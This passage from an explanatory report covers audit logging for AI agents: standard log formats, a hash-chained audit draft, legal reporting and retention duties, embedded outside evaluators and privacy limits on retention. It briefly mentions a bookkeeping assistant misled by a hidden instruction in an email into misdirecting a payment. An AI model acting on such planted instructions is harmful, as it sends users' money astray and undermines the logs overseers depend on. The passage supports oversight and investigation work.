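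This fallback also has to be set up in advance, because the agents must apply their keys as they write. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the researchers did not test it against someone trying to remove or forge it. The signal identifies who wrote which words but not which tools an agent used, so it could not replace the record of the bookkeeper's payment.

### Formats that are still changing

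Investigators could compare logs from different products more easily if the products used the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity, is developing a shared vocabulary. Its *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* cover inputs and outputs, performance measures, model operations and agents' steps.

OpenTelemetry's field names for generative AI are still changing. Version 1.37 replaced "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", according to Greptime (2026), so a search for one name could miss logs that use the other. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* tell makers of existing software not to switch versions by default, so both names may remain in use for some time. The project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there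 by 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). Even settled names wouldn't ensure that a company records a field, keeps it or protects it from alteration.

Sharif's format is designed for evidence. Every entry identifies the agent, session, action and outcome, and includes the previous entry's hash. But the format bans raw inputs and outputs from the audit trail, which stores their hashes instead. An examiner can use these hashes to check a transcript, but can't read the account number from the audit trail alone. They could still hash the details on the bank's record in the same way and see whether the results match. An intruder could test guesses like this too, so hashing short, predictable details gives limited privacy.

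Sharif submitted the format to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The IETF lists the first version as an individual draft, which anyone can submit. The current version expires on 19 February 2027.

*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) sought a common way to link records of what a user intended, what permission an agent had and what it did on other companies' services. With such a link, the bookkeeper's investigator might not have needed a payment reference to connect the transcript to the bank's entry. The IETF declined Kühlewind's request for a session on the subject in July 2026. Work continues in another individual IETF draft, updated in September.

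### Duties to report and duties to keep logs

A law can require a company to report an incident without requiring it to keep the records that would explain the incident.

| Law | Duty to report | Duty to keep logs of use | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incidents, normally within 15 days | At least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, "without undue delay" | No fixed period | August 2025 |
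| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | No fixed period | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | No fixed period | 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and their providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to two dates, the earlier for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Sharif's proposal still gives August 2026 as the date for these duties.

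A deployer with this duty couldn't rely on the developer's API logs if the developer deletes them after 30 days. But the bookkeeper's employer probably doesn't have this duty, because paying suppliers is not one of the listed uses.

The American laws apply to the largest AI developers. New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Both states' reporting rules target severe incidents, such as deaths caused by losing control of a model, so they wouldn't cover a misdirected invoice.

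Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice, which called for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". A developer that had kept no logs could reconstruct less of that chain, so it can meet a reporting deadline and still have little to report.

The EU's duty may also not cover models that a developer uses only internally. The Next Web notes that the duty begins when a company places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the research model behind most of the July attack. The duty may still have covered the agents that ran on the public GPT-5.6 Sol.

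US authorities have used their general legal powers. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI weeks after the 15 states' preservation demand, but neither measure can recover deleted logs. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants a law requiring companies to publish agents' traces, including what engineers asked for. The public would then see material that Ezell and colleagues would reserve for investigators.

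### Assessors inside the companies

Some developers now give outsiders access before an incident. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

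OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) lists METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as the assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An assessor who is already inside a company could find a gap in its logging while there is still time to fix it, unlike the investigators who arrived after the Hugging Face attack. But a redaction could remove the detail that an outsider needs, and if a report about a faulty recorder appeared two months late, API logs with a 30-day limit would be gone before customers knew to ask for them. An assessor's access also does not give a customer, such as the bookkeeper's employer, any right to the records of its own incident.

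### The case for keeping less

An agent's log can expose people who never used the agent, such as the colleagues and suppliers whose emails enter the transcript when the bookkeeper's assistant searches her mailbox. A thief could steal the log, and a court could order the company to hand it over, as in the New York Times case.

Data-protection law also limits what companies may keep. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with this principle. They suggest redaction and restricted access, but do not establish which protections would leave the records detailed enough for an audit. Companies also have a reason to keep less, because detailed records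 may increase their liability.

These are good reasons not to keep every session for years, but a company can keep less and still prepare for an investigation. Ezell and colleagues recommend a short default period that the company extends when an incident needs investigating. This works only if somebody notices the harm before that period ends, and nobody did in the bookkeeper's case.

The default retention period should reflect how long a harm usually takes to appear. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer retention for agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases. An employer could keep sessions for six months if they include a payment, and delete them after 30 days if the assistant only drafted letters.

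Redacting a log can protect the people mentioned in it, but redacting too early can destroy evidence. An email that misled the assistant might look irrelevant until an investigator finds the hidden instruction in it. A company could keep the full log under strict access controls for the retention period and redact only the copies it shares.

If someone has a right to have their data erased, Sharif's format replaces the entry with a marker that records when and why it was deleted. The marker keeps the original hash, so an examiner can still check the entries on either side. But a person under investigation could request erasure. The GDPR allows organisations to keep data they need for legal claims, so the company should check for a legal hold before it deletes anything.

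The user could also hold the only full copy, as with WhatsApp's Private Processing reports, while the developer stores just the final hash of each session to check that copy against. The bookkeeper could still delete the file or lose the laptop, so an employer that lets an assistant make payments would need a second copy somewhere neither she nor the assistant can edit it.
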